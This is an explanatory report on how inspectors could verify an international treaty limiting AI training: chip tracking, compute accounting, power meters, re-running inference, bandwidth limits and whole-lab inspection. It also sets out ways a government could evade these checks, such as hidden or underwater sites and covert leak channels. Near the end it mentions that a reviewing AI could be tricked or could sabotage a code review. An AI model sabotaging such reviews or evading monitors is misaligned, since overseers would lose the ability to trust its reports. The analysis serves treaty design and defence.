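Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, because a determined government could hide a data center. Five thousand H100s use about as much power as 5,500 American homes. When they wrote in 2024, about 500 data centers worldwide already had a capacity above 10 MW, so one more site of that size would not stand out. A government could also power a hidden site with a naval reactor, which can produce tens of megawatts of electricity or more. Each year, new chips do about 1.6 times as much work with the same power, so the same amount of computing will become easier to hide.

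Most data centers also aren't used for AI. Inspectors who searched them all would spend much of their time in irrelevant buildings, some of which hold classified government networks. AI chips are closer to what an agreement would restrict, and fewer than 20 factories make them.

If an agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips, searching for buildings might work well enough. Scher and Thiergart would use both approaches in any case. The table lists the main methods. Most of the waiting times are estimates they made in November 2024, assuming that governments really want an agreement.

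| Method | What it can detect | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production records | New chips that leave a factory unrecorded | Company books and entry to chip, memory and packaging plants | Usable now if host governments agree |
| Chain of custody | Chips that disappear after leaving the factory | Transfer records and spot checks | Simple technology, but no records for many chips already sold |
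| Registration | Declarations that do not match sales records | Owners' declarations and sellers' books | Less than a year |
| On-site counts, seals and cameras | Chips that leave a declared site | Entry to data centers, but not to code | Less than a year for counts, two for guarded gates |
| Location by signal delay | Registered chips that move or stop answering | An internet connection and a secure key on each chip | Two to four years |
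| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared sites | None for satellites, grid records for power | Usable now for sites above about 10 MW |
| Intelligence and tips | Potentially a site of any size | None, though cooperation helps | Usable now, with uncertain results |

### Following new chips from the factory

A factory etches processors onto silicon wafers, a packaging plant joins each processor to stacks of fast memory, and a server maker installs the finished chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

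With so few companies involved, inspectors could check one company's books against another's. If a packaging plant bought memory for 100,000 chips but recorded only 95,000 finished chips, it would have to show inspectors the unused memory or the 5,000 chips that failed testing. Cameras and resident inspectors would make it harder for a plant to falsify both its stock and its records.

*How to Catch a GPU* judges that tracking newly made chips would be technically sufficient today, because governments could halt production at any factory whose output they could not follow. Secret factories are not yet a realistic danger, since advanced chips need plants too large and complex to hide. Someone might invent a simpler way to make chips, but Barnett points out that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. If no new chips escape tracking, inspectors have to find the hidden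 ones only once, at the start of the agreement.

A chain of custody would continue the record after a chip leaves the factory. Each chip would carry an identity number that is hard to forge, and its owners would report every sale and move until it was destroyed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check random samples instead of every chip.

Sampling works well at a single site. If m chips are missing from a declared stock of N, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − m/N)^n. Suppose a company has secretly removed 800 chips from a site that should hold 10,000. Inspectors who asked to see 36 chips would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If the 800 came from a world stock of 20 million, inspectors would need to ask for about 75,000 chips for the same chance, which would be a lot of work but feasible.

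Honest mistakes are a more serious problem. If owners had lost track of one chip in a thousand, 20,000 chips would be missing worldwide for harmless reasons, and 800 stolen ones could easily go unnoticed among them. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise when inspectors rely on sampling. Broken chips pose a similar problem, because someone could report a chip as scrap and then repair it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction.

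### Registering and counting chips already sold

To enforce MIRI's 16-chip limit, officials would compare owners' declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. They would start with the largest groups of chips, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few places.

| Size of group, in H100s | Target for having all of them under monitoring |
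|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | Day 100 |
| More than 16 | Two years |

The timetable assumes that governments have prepared in advance. It also allows too long to find small groups of chips. Officials would have two years to find a group of 80 chips, but those chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in one year, or in less than five months at the rate Scher and colleagues assume.

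At a declared site, inspectors would read the identity numbers of a sample of chips and count the rest. Between visits, cameras would watch the chips, and seals would show whether anyone had opened a server. Guards from both sides could check everything that passed through a few gates, much as American inspectors did outside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors check a site's design during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, so that nobody can add a hidden room.

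None of this requires access to a company's code or models, so it should be easier to accept than checks on what the chips are doing. But it covers only declared sites, and cameras there would not detect unregistered chips kept elsewhere.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away.

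Network traffic can delay a chip's reply to a server, but the signal can't travel faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Combining the limits from several servers can narrow the chip's location to a region. This may suit governments willing to reveal which country a chip is in but not which building. A hidden chip would not answer, so inspectors would still need a register of chips to notice the missing reply.

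The secret key is the weak point, because a government that extracted it from a chip could put it in another device, leave that device at the declared site and move the real chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a government that can take them apart, and they expect more secure chips to need at least two years of development.

It might be quicker to put a small secure processor next to each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. This would take an estimated one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. But technicians can fit the case only to chips they can reach, so it would help inspectors keep track of known chips but not find hidden ones.

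New chips could be designed to stop working unless an inspectorate kept renewing their licenses. Any that were hidden would then become useless even if nobody found them. However, whoever issued the licenses could also shut down a rival's legitimate data centers. Baker and colleagues mention proposals that would require several parties to approve a shutdown, but the chips would still need much better protection against tampering than today's chips have.

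### Searching for hidden sites

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, mainly by spotting the cooling equipment. Completing a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year takes a site of about that size. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding groups of 10,000 chips, somewhat useful for 1,000, and not useful for 100.

Power use can also reveal large sites. Satellites can detect the transmission lines that supply them, and burying the lines would be slow and leave visible signs of construction. A cheater might therefore take over a building that already uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminum smelter or a desalination plant. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors visit such buildings too.

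*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a government could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The chips would need 150 to 200 MW, which existing types of undersea cable could deliver, and seawater would cool them. Once the site was running, satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water.

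Repairs would be much harder underwater. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians on land can replace a faulty part or reconnect a cable, but nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule. The builders would also need a shipyard able to make the capsules and one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay the power cables. Satellites and ship-tracking signals could reveal this work. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would more likely hide chips underground or in a disguised building on land.

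That conclusion applies to very large training runs. At Meta's failure rate, a run on 800 chips would be interrupted only every two or three days, so repairs would be a much smaller obstacle. But anyone with so few chips could keep them in an ordinary warehouse and would have little reason to put them underwater.

Inspectors who found a suspicious building would still need to get inside. MIRI's draft would allow up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search any vehicles that left in the meantime. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious but would not prove that there were chips inside.

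For smaller sites, governments would depend mostly on intelligence. They could intercept communications, question the technicians and suppliers who build data centers, or set up fake sales to catch smugglers. Intelligence agencies can do much of this without the other country's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. Baker and colleagues therefore treat intelligence and whistleblower programs as main methods, and satellites and site inspections as supplements. But a small project might involve only a few carefully chosen people, so nobody knows how often these methods would succeed.

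### What if training is spread over many small sites?

Developers prefer to train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange so much data. But they can also spread training across several sites by giving each site a copy of the model, training each copy on different data, and regularly combining the results. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers, and researchers have developed methods that work over slower connections because they combine the results less often.

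Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100 chips divided among 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and use about 6 MW, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably. They think a government determined to cheat could easily afford to divide a training run this way, even if doing so made the run 30 percent more expensive.

Chip records are less vulnerable to this tactic. If 100,000 chips have disappeared from the records, inspectors have the same evidence of a violation whether the chips are in one building or twenty. But cheats could exploit the exemption for small owners. MIRI's draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and five such groups would have the 80 chips needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. The draft would forbid the groups from training together, but each would look legal from the outside, and no chips would be missing from the records.

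Barnett lists several possible responses. Governments could limit the memory in an unmonitored group of chips, which would make it harder to hold a large model there. They could lower the 16-chip limit, but would then have to inspect many more laboratories and small firms. Internet providers could look for the regular exchanges of data that such training requires, though a skilled cheat might disguise them. Otherwise, intelligence agencies would have to detect the training.

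Consumer hardware would be even harder to control, because so many people own powerful gaming chips. Developers do not currently train frontier models on these chips, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice an attempt to combine a very large number of them.

### How do China's own chips change the count?

TSMC's records would not cover chips that China makes in its own factories. Huawei is forecast to produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which is reassuring about the American lead but much less so about inspectors' ability to find a small number of hidden chips. If Chinese factories made the equivalent of 200,000 H100s a year and did not report 1 percent of them, they would add the equivalent of 2,000 hidden H100s every year, more than twice the 800 needed for a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

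The main Chinese factories are known, so the difficulty is getting access to them. Inspectors would need to count the wafers going in and the chips coming out. Some chips always fail testing, so a factory could record good chips as defective unless inspectors watched the tests and the disposal. Inspectors would also have to convert each Chinese model into H100-equivalents, because the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power if some are several times faster than others.

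China would face the same problem in reverse, because its inspectors might never be allowed into TSMC's factories. It would then have to trust someone else's count of most of the world's advanced chips. It would also need to count the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which do not appear in Nvidia's sales records.

For now, inspectors could partly check China's AI chip production by estimating how much fast memory it can get from the three foreign suppliers, because a shortage of that memory helps limit how many chips it can finish. They would also need to know about stockpiles and smuggled memory, and this method will become less useful as Chinese companies learn to make more of their own memory.

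## How could inspectors tell what the chips are used for?

Inspectors could count every chip in a data center and still not know whether the chips were running a model for customers or training a banned one. They could not watch the calculations directly, because that would expose the company's model and its customers' data. Most proposals therefore rely on compute accounting, in which the company declares what its chips did and inspectors check a sample of the declarations. The company then shows that the declared work used nearly all of the chips' capacity, leaving too little for a violation.

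### How compute accounting works

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to add up each customer's work:

compute in FLOP = peak speed of one chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. If their owner could account for 99 percent of that, 10^24 FLOP a month would remain unexplained. Under a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could tolerate that gap, because it would take more than eight years to add up to one banned run. MIRI's draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, so the same gap would be enough for a banned run every month.

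A company could also easily misstate its utilization. Suppose it says its chips ran at 35 percent of peak speed when they ran at 40. It would have finished the declared work in seven-eighths of the reported time, and could have used the rest for about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden work each month. Inspectors would need their own estimate of how fast each job should run to question any that looked too slow. Baker and colleagues list making that estimate among the unsolved research problems.

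A customer could also split a large job among several cloud companies so that each saw only part of it. The companies would have to pool their records to notice.

### Shavit's scheme

Much of the current work builds on a 2023 design. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training runs without showing inspectors the model. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.) It has four steps:

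1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from data. Anyone with the data can recompute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the data.
2. The company keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved along the way.
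3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read their hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the company must produce a transcript that leads to that snapshot. Inspectors choose a few short stretches of the transcript and repeat the training in a computer cluster that both sides trust. If the results nearly match, they accept the transcript and check it against the rules.

The snapshots have to come at random moments, or the company could load a harmless model just before each one. It should be difficult to invent a harmless training history for a real snapshot, because its numbers depend on the exact data and settings. But Shavit could not prove this, and researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the test. He suggested making companies commit to their data and settings before training begins. This is hard to do with reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts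 at tasks create the training data during the run.

Inspectors can detect a forbidden run by catching only one of the chips used for it. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 800 of them for such a run, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. By the sampling formula for missing chips, inspectors who make 373 random checks will find at least one of the 800 with probability 1 − 0.992^373, or about 95 percent.

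That calculation assumes every check is accurate. If a check detected a chip put to prohibited use only half the time, inspectors would need about 750 checks. If checks also wrongly flagged 1 percent of chips put to permitted use, those 750 would produce seven or eight false alarms, and inspectors would need a way to show that these were false without making the company reveal all its secrets.

Shavit calculated how many checks a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a banned run within 30 days of its end.

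| Size of run | Checks a year for a company with 100,000 chips | Checks a year for 10 million chips worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

By the same method, enforcing MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 7,600 checks a year at that company, or one chip in 13. Faster chips make cheating harder to catch, because a cheater needs fewer of them. Shavit estimated that if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching training runs of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 checks a year and about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many frontier chips as he assumed, which would roughly double the work.

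The scheme also has a built-in delay. A snapshot from early in a run can't prove that the run exceeded the limit, since the company might have stopped before reaching it. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit. Inspectors who wanted to catch a run sooner would have to set their own threshold lower and check more chips.

Later researchers have made two main changes to the design. Their versions check inference as well as training, and many no longer rely on the AI chip to record its own activity accurately.

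### Security features inside the chip

The chip is the best place to observe a calculation. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved control software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. It could also prevent the company from deleting certificates, so inspectors would know they had the full list. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any they studied.

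However, both governments would have to trust the chip's designer, its factory and its security. China would have to rely on American chips made in Taiwan, and the United States on chips from Huawei. These protections also have a poor security record. According to Intel, researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Chipmakers have reason to put speed ahead of security, and they usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory.

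Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all of the roughly 20 million existing frontier chips would cost about $600 billion. Security features built into chips are therefore more promising for an agreement in the 2030s than for one in the next few years.

### Network taps and sealed enclosures

Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to existing chips. A network tap records the data that passes through a cable. Taps between servers could show whether the traffic matched the declared work, while taps on the cables leaving the building could show what went in and out.

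*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a tap for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The tap computes a hash of everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors can later choose some hashes at random and require the company to produce the original data inside a secure facility, where a computer checks that the declared work produces that data. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

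Each side has reason to fear that the other has rigged the device. The company worries that the device will send out secrets along with the hashes, and the inspectors worry that the company will hide messages in its ordinary traffic. An earlier survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a powerful government, so this design doesn't require either side to trust the other's processors. Glass splitters send each side a copy of the light signal, which lets the company confirm that only hashes leave. To make hidden messages harder to send, the device also evens out the timing of messages and replaces the freely chosen parts of their labels with random numbers that both sides help generate.

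This closes many hidden channels, but a company could still hide information in small variations in a model's answers. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, a data center with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model that way in less than three days. Making the model's answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The design also assumes that every cable and radio signal out of the building passes through a tap, which inspectors would have to confirm physically. It keeps a company from getting the results of hidden work out, but it does not stop the work itself. Hidden research that ended in a one-line answer would be especially hard to catch.

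A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put the monitoring closer to the chip, using a secure processor in a tamper-proof case like the one that could confirm a chip's location. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips it may exchange data with. Because the processor is separate, engineers could design it for security without slowing the AI chip. Both governments would still need to trust the device. Baker and colleagues propose simple, published designs that both sides examine, joint supervision of the factory, and random inspections in which technicians take some devices apart.

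### Power meters

Every calculation uses electricity, so inspectors could also put a meter on the power supply. The meter would be outside the company's machines, and inspectors could protect it from tampering. It measures only a total:

total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead such as cooling.

Inspectors would not know exactly how much energy the declared work should need. Suppose an honest company might use anything from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours for it. A company that needed only 80 could use another 20 for hidden work and stay within that range. If each hidden operation took as much energy as a declared one, the company could do a quarter as much hidden work as declared work. It would also need spare time on the chips, so it could not add hidden work to a machine that was already fully occupied.

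In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy an A100, an older Nvidia chip, uses per operation varies greatly with the number format, and also with the data. In the worst case, inspectors with a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to everything the chip could have done in the declared format. That limit is theoretical, but in a practical test the researchers also hid a substantial amount of extra work while keeping the total energy use consistent with the declared work.

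The limit on hidden work fell to about a third of the chip's capacity if inspectors could re-run the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed. With further assumptions about the type of hidden work, it fell to about 6 percent. No method of checking the clock speed is ready to use yet. If the 6 percent figure held for a data center with 100,000 chips, the hidden work could use the equivalent of 6,000 chips at full capacity, far more than the 800 needed to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year.

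These results are for single chips of one type, and Kimpson and colleagues do not know how to extend them to a whole building with shared power and cooling. They used only total energy, and the pattern of power use over time, or an antenna that picked up the clock speed, might reveal more. For now, power readings are good evidence that chips are switched off but only weak evidence of what running chips are doing.

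### Re-running part of the declared work

A power meter cannot confirm that the declared work happened at all. The direct way to check is to do some of it again.

Inference is hard to check by rerunning it and comparing the outputs, because the same input can produce different outputs. Computers round numbers at every step, so the result can depend slightly on the order of the operations, which changes with the number of customers using the system. In one experiment, researchers gave a model the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and got 80 different answers.

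Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a test of whether a company is running the model it declared. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using random numbers to choose among likely tokens. If the company and the inspector run the same model with the same random numbers, they should nearly always get the same token. In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. Where they differed, the test measured how far the company's token was from the inspector's. After 300 tokens, it could distinguish the declared model from a cheaper, compressed version almost perfectly. A second test, which compared compact summaries of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens.

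Re-running the work takes less computing time than doing it originally because the inspector already has the full answer and can process all of it at once. Companies also have commercial reasons to adopt such tests. Karvonen and colleagues mention an error in Anthropic's service that made its answers worse for weeks before anyone noticed.

The tests worked less well when the two sides used different chips. One large model gave slightly different results on A100s and H200s, so the inspector had to tolerate larger differences, and a small change in the declared settings became harder to detect. This would matter between the United States and China, since Chinese inspectors using Huawei chips to check a run on Nvidia chips would have to allow for such differences. They could instead use Nvidia chips and monitor all traffic in and out, or reproduce the Nvidia chip's rounding exactly in software.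 Repeating a calculation exactly on the same type of chip is becoming more practical. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that makes the calculations of its V4 model repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

This method is weaker for training. Inspectors can divide a run into blocks and repeat a few of them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does this for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, and runs the checks in protected hardware. Each block can be checked separately, so many machines can share the work. But a company might design its data or code so that the repeated blocks look right even though the declared history of the run is false. Baker and colleagues still consider detecting such designs an open problem.

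Zero-knowledge proofs, the kind of cryptographic proof Dong described, would avoid re-running the work, but they are far too slow for frontier models. One system needed 803 seconds to prove each step of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days of preparation.

Re-running a secret model therefore needs a cluster that both governments trust. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of it. The inspectors would supply, guard and operate the computers, so that they could trust the results. The company's side would control the surrounding room, block radio signals, and search people leaving, so that it could be sure its model stayed inside. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, likewise concludes that one workable system would combine a data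 center verified by both sides with special-purpose monitoring devices in ordinary data centers.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Some rules would depend on what a model can do. A government might want to test whether a rival's model could help build a biological weapon, but the rival would not hand over the weights. The government would also want to keep its questions secret, because a company that knew them could train its model to answer them wrongly.

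Confidential computing is a set of chip features meant to let inspectors test a model without either side seeing the other's material. Each side encrypts its material and gives access only to a program that both have examined. The chip runs the program and signs the result. If the program can report only "pass" or "fail", the test reveals very little about the model.

The UK AI Security Institute has used the technique in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot is the closest thing so far to the confidential tests an agreement would need. But its participants were cooperating, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break into current versions of the hardware. The two governments could instead run the test in a shared cluster, where the company's side would physically control what left the room.

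Inspectors would also have to confirm that the company deployed the same model it had submitted for testing. They could compare a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the deployed ones, or re-run some customer requests on the tested model and compare the answers. These checks would not make the test better at finding dangerous abilities. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so both sides might agree on the result and still be wrong about the danger.

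### Limiting the traffic between groups of chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical, so that inspectors need to know less about each calculation. Chips that train one model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mainly send out text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes a similar idea from a 2024 RAND report, which is to restrict chips so that nobody can join them into large clusters.

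A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it once over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. If the groups had to do that after every training step, the transfers alone would take half a year for 10,000 steps.

Text needs much less capacity. If each of the 128 chips produced 2,000 tokens a second and each token took 17 bits, the group would send a little over 4 megabits a second. Commercial services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which would raise the total to roughly 400 megabits a second. The company would therefore have to add the formatting outside the restricted connection. A limit set for text would also hinder services that produce images or video.

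But the groups do not have to synchronize after every step. Each could train its own copy of the model for four hours and then spend 27 minutes combining it with the others, so the chips would wait only 10 percent of the time. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient, but a cheater might accept that. A limit of 1 gigabit a second is therefore too high. At 5 megabits a second, one exchange would take 3.7 days, and keeping the waiting time to 10 percent would allow only about ten exchanges a year. Companies could compress the data they exchange, so the limit would need a safety margin.

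This method works less well for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, in which the model attempts many tasks. Restricted groups of chips could generate those attempts and send them as ordinary text to another group, which could use them for training. Sending the updated model back over the slow connection would take time, but attempts from a slightly outdated model can still be useful. Inspectors could not tell from the amount of traffic alone whether the text was going to a customer or to a training run. They would have to follow it to its destination and check what the recipient did with it.

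A single group of 128 H100s can also do a lot of training by itself. At 40 percent utilization, it performs about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is more than MIRI's draft allows for one run, and the group could exceed the draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in a little over three weeks. Bandwidth limits suit an agreement that bans only very large runs, because reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year would take more than 60 such groups working together.

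### More research or more access?

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. The table shows what has happened with each method since then.

| Method | Furthest work so far | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | UK pilot of confidential tests | Much stronger hardware, probably new chips |
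| Network taps on outside cables | Software simulation, taps for a pilot under development | A few months of work by a small team for a demonstration device |
| FlexHEGs | Designs | Less than two years to design and test one version, then installation |
| Power meters | Measurements on single A100s | A way to check clock speed, and a method for whole data centers |
| Re-running inference | Published software, tested on open models | A trusted cluster for secret models |
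| Re-running training | Research methods, some of which others have fooled | Reliable ways to detect false transcripts |
| Bandwidth limits | Design study | Minor changes to existing equipment, and physical monitoring |

Two companies are building larger tests. Amodo is combining network taps with the DiFR test on a rack of H200 chips. According to Amodo, the startup Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment and invited a government-funded team to attack it. The attackers control the test plan and publish their findings, including failures. Amodo's account gives no results for either project. The attacks on Lucid's equipment should be more informative than a demonstration, because a method that works on a cooperative company may fail against one that is trying to cheat.

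AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for any of this. Inspectors could work on-site, question employees and examine the hardware by hand, which it says would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Scher and Thiergart partly agree. They say greater access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often replace technology that does not exist yet, and they think verification is feasible even if governments need it very soon.

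How much inspectors' access can replace research on new verification technology depends on the rule they are checking. Inspectors inside a data center could confirm today, without seeing any code, that chips were switched off or that nobody had connected groups of chips with faster cables. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, or that a company used only 19 percent of its compute for research, as Larsen and Dean propose, they would have to know what the chips were calculating. Without the new technology, a rival's inspectors would have to read the code and possibly examine the model, and the United States would risk giving away much of its lead.

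Governments that wanted an agreement in 2027 would therefore probably have to choose a crude rule, such as shutting down some chips or strictly limiting connections. Milder forms of pacing would cost the companies less but need the verification methods that are furthest from ready. A two-year FlexHEG project started now would finish in late 2028, and workers would still have to install the devices. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have fully automated AI research by then.

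## How could research and the people who do it be checked?

Even if inspectors accounted for every chip in the world, AI could still improve, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same hardware. MIRI's draft treaty therefore bans some research too. To enforce such a ban, inspectors would have to find out what people are working on, which is harder than counting chips and much more intrusive.

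### How much can a small group discover?

Scher (2026), who is also lead author on MIRI's draft, asks in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* how governments could enforce such a ban. He cites a study of the new algorithms behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those algorithms with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. At 40 percent of peak speed, eight H100s do that much work in four days. They cost about $240,000, and MIRI's draft would let anyone own twice as many without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

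But a good result in a small experiment does not guarantee a better frontier model. Developers report that many ideas stop working at larger scale, and that some of the most important help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Anyone who wanted to test an idea properly would need more chips, which would make them easier to detect.

Few people have the necessary skills, either. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter to frontier development. He also makes a guess, which he calls speculative, that if governments made the research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of today's level, because most people and investors obey the law. Better algorithms now make training about three times as efficient each year. If progress fell in proportion to effort, that yearly gain would be at most about 12 percent.

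AI systems that could do the research themselves would remove much of this protection. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, not human experts who might reveal it. An agreement would be easier to enforce if it were signed before that point.

### Putting inspectors inside the companies

Most of the devices in the last section are meant to let a company prove something without revealing its secrets. In an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, propose "whole-lab inspection", which would give up most of that secrecy.

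American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They could enter offices and data centers, question employees, and read but not change the company's code, messages, work records and computing logs. Choussat and Khoja think this would be simple to set up because companies already log their experiments. Most also record their employees' screens and keystrokes, according to the article.

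With that access, inspectors could enforce several kinds of limit:

- On automated research, they could audit the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long an AI agent works unsupervised, and stop AI systems from starting training runs or approving releases.
- On post-training, they could see which abilities the training tasks target and allow only approved ones, such as safety or medicine. They could also block the release of a model that had improved too much.
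- On hardware, they could confirm that a data center was able only to run finished models, and that its emergency shutdown worked.

Choussat and Khoja say none of this requires new technology. They expect inspections alone to support many years of delay, which would give engineers time to build verification methods that reveal less. If they are right, governments could adopt a crude rule now and replace it with a milder one in several years.

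### Does whole-lab inspection really need no new technology?

The most obvious drawback is the loss of trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that companies are already losing them. Employees change jobs and publish research, insiders can take bribes, and governments can break into the companies' networks. A country that raced ahead would soon lose its methods to its rival anyway.

That reply is only partly convincing, because stealing a secret takes time and may fail, while an inspector could just read it. Anthropic, at least, still thinks it has secrets worth protecting. When it let staff from the testing group METR into its offices in October 2026, it withheld the design of its models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company feared leaks because such evaluators may also work for other companies.

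While both countries obeyed the limits, a stolen training method would be of little use to either. But if the agreement collapsed, China could resume development with American methods, and only a larger stock of chips would keep the United States ahead. The United States therefore has more to lose from whole-lab inspection. It would also have to accept far more intrusive inspection than it did under the Cold War treaties that Choussat and Khoja cite as precedents, whose inspectors counted warheads under covers.

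The inspectorate would be a target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and in May probed its systems, trying and failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses. An inspectorate that could read the code and messages of every frontier company would attract much more determined attackers. An inspector working for a rival government could also note weaknesses in a company's network for a later attack.

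The amount of material to read is another problem. Anthropic has six resident evaluators for a company of roughly 5,000 people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up. More inspectors would help, but understanding a message is harder than finding it. OpenAI's own staff noticed signs of the Hugging Face break-in weeks beforehand but did not understand what they meant.

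Choussat and Khoja suggest having AI systems search the records and pass suspicious items to people. Scher proposes something similar for code, with software that reports only possible violations so that inspectors never see the rest. But he warns that someone might trick the reviewing AI, or the AI might sabotage the review. Both sides would also need proof that the AI had reviewed all the right code. Dependable automated review would be a new technology, though inspectors could use an imperfect version in the meantime.

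Auditing the largest computing jobs would also miss small ones. At a company with 100,000 chips, an experiment on eight of them uses 0.008 percent of the total. Inspectors would be much better at catching a large training run, which needs many chips and produces many logs and conversations.

A company or government could also move the forbidden work elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja answer that inspectors could find such projects by tracking chips and searching for large sites. These methods work fairly well for finding tens of thousands of chips but badly for finding eight, as earlier sections showed.

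Scher suggests a way to catch some of those hidden projects later. Inspectors could review the code for every large training run on declared chips and look for undisclosed algorithms. A secret team could still invent a better method, but it could not use the method on the world's largest data centers without exposing it. These reviews would not stop a government that also had a large secret data center.

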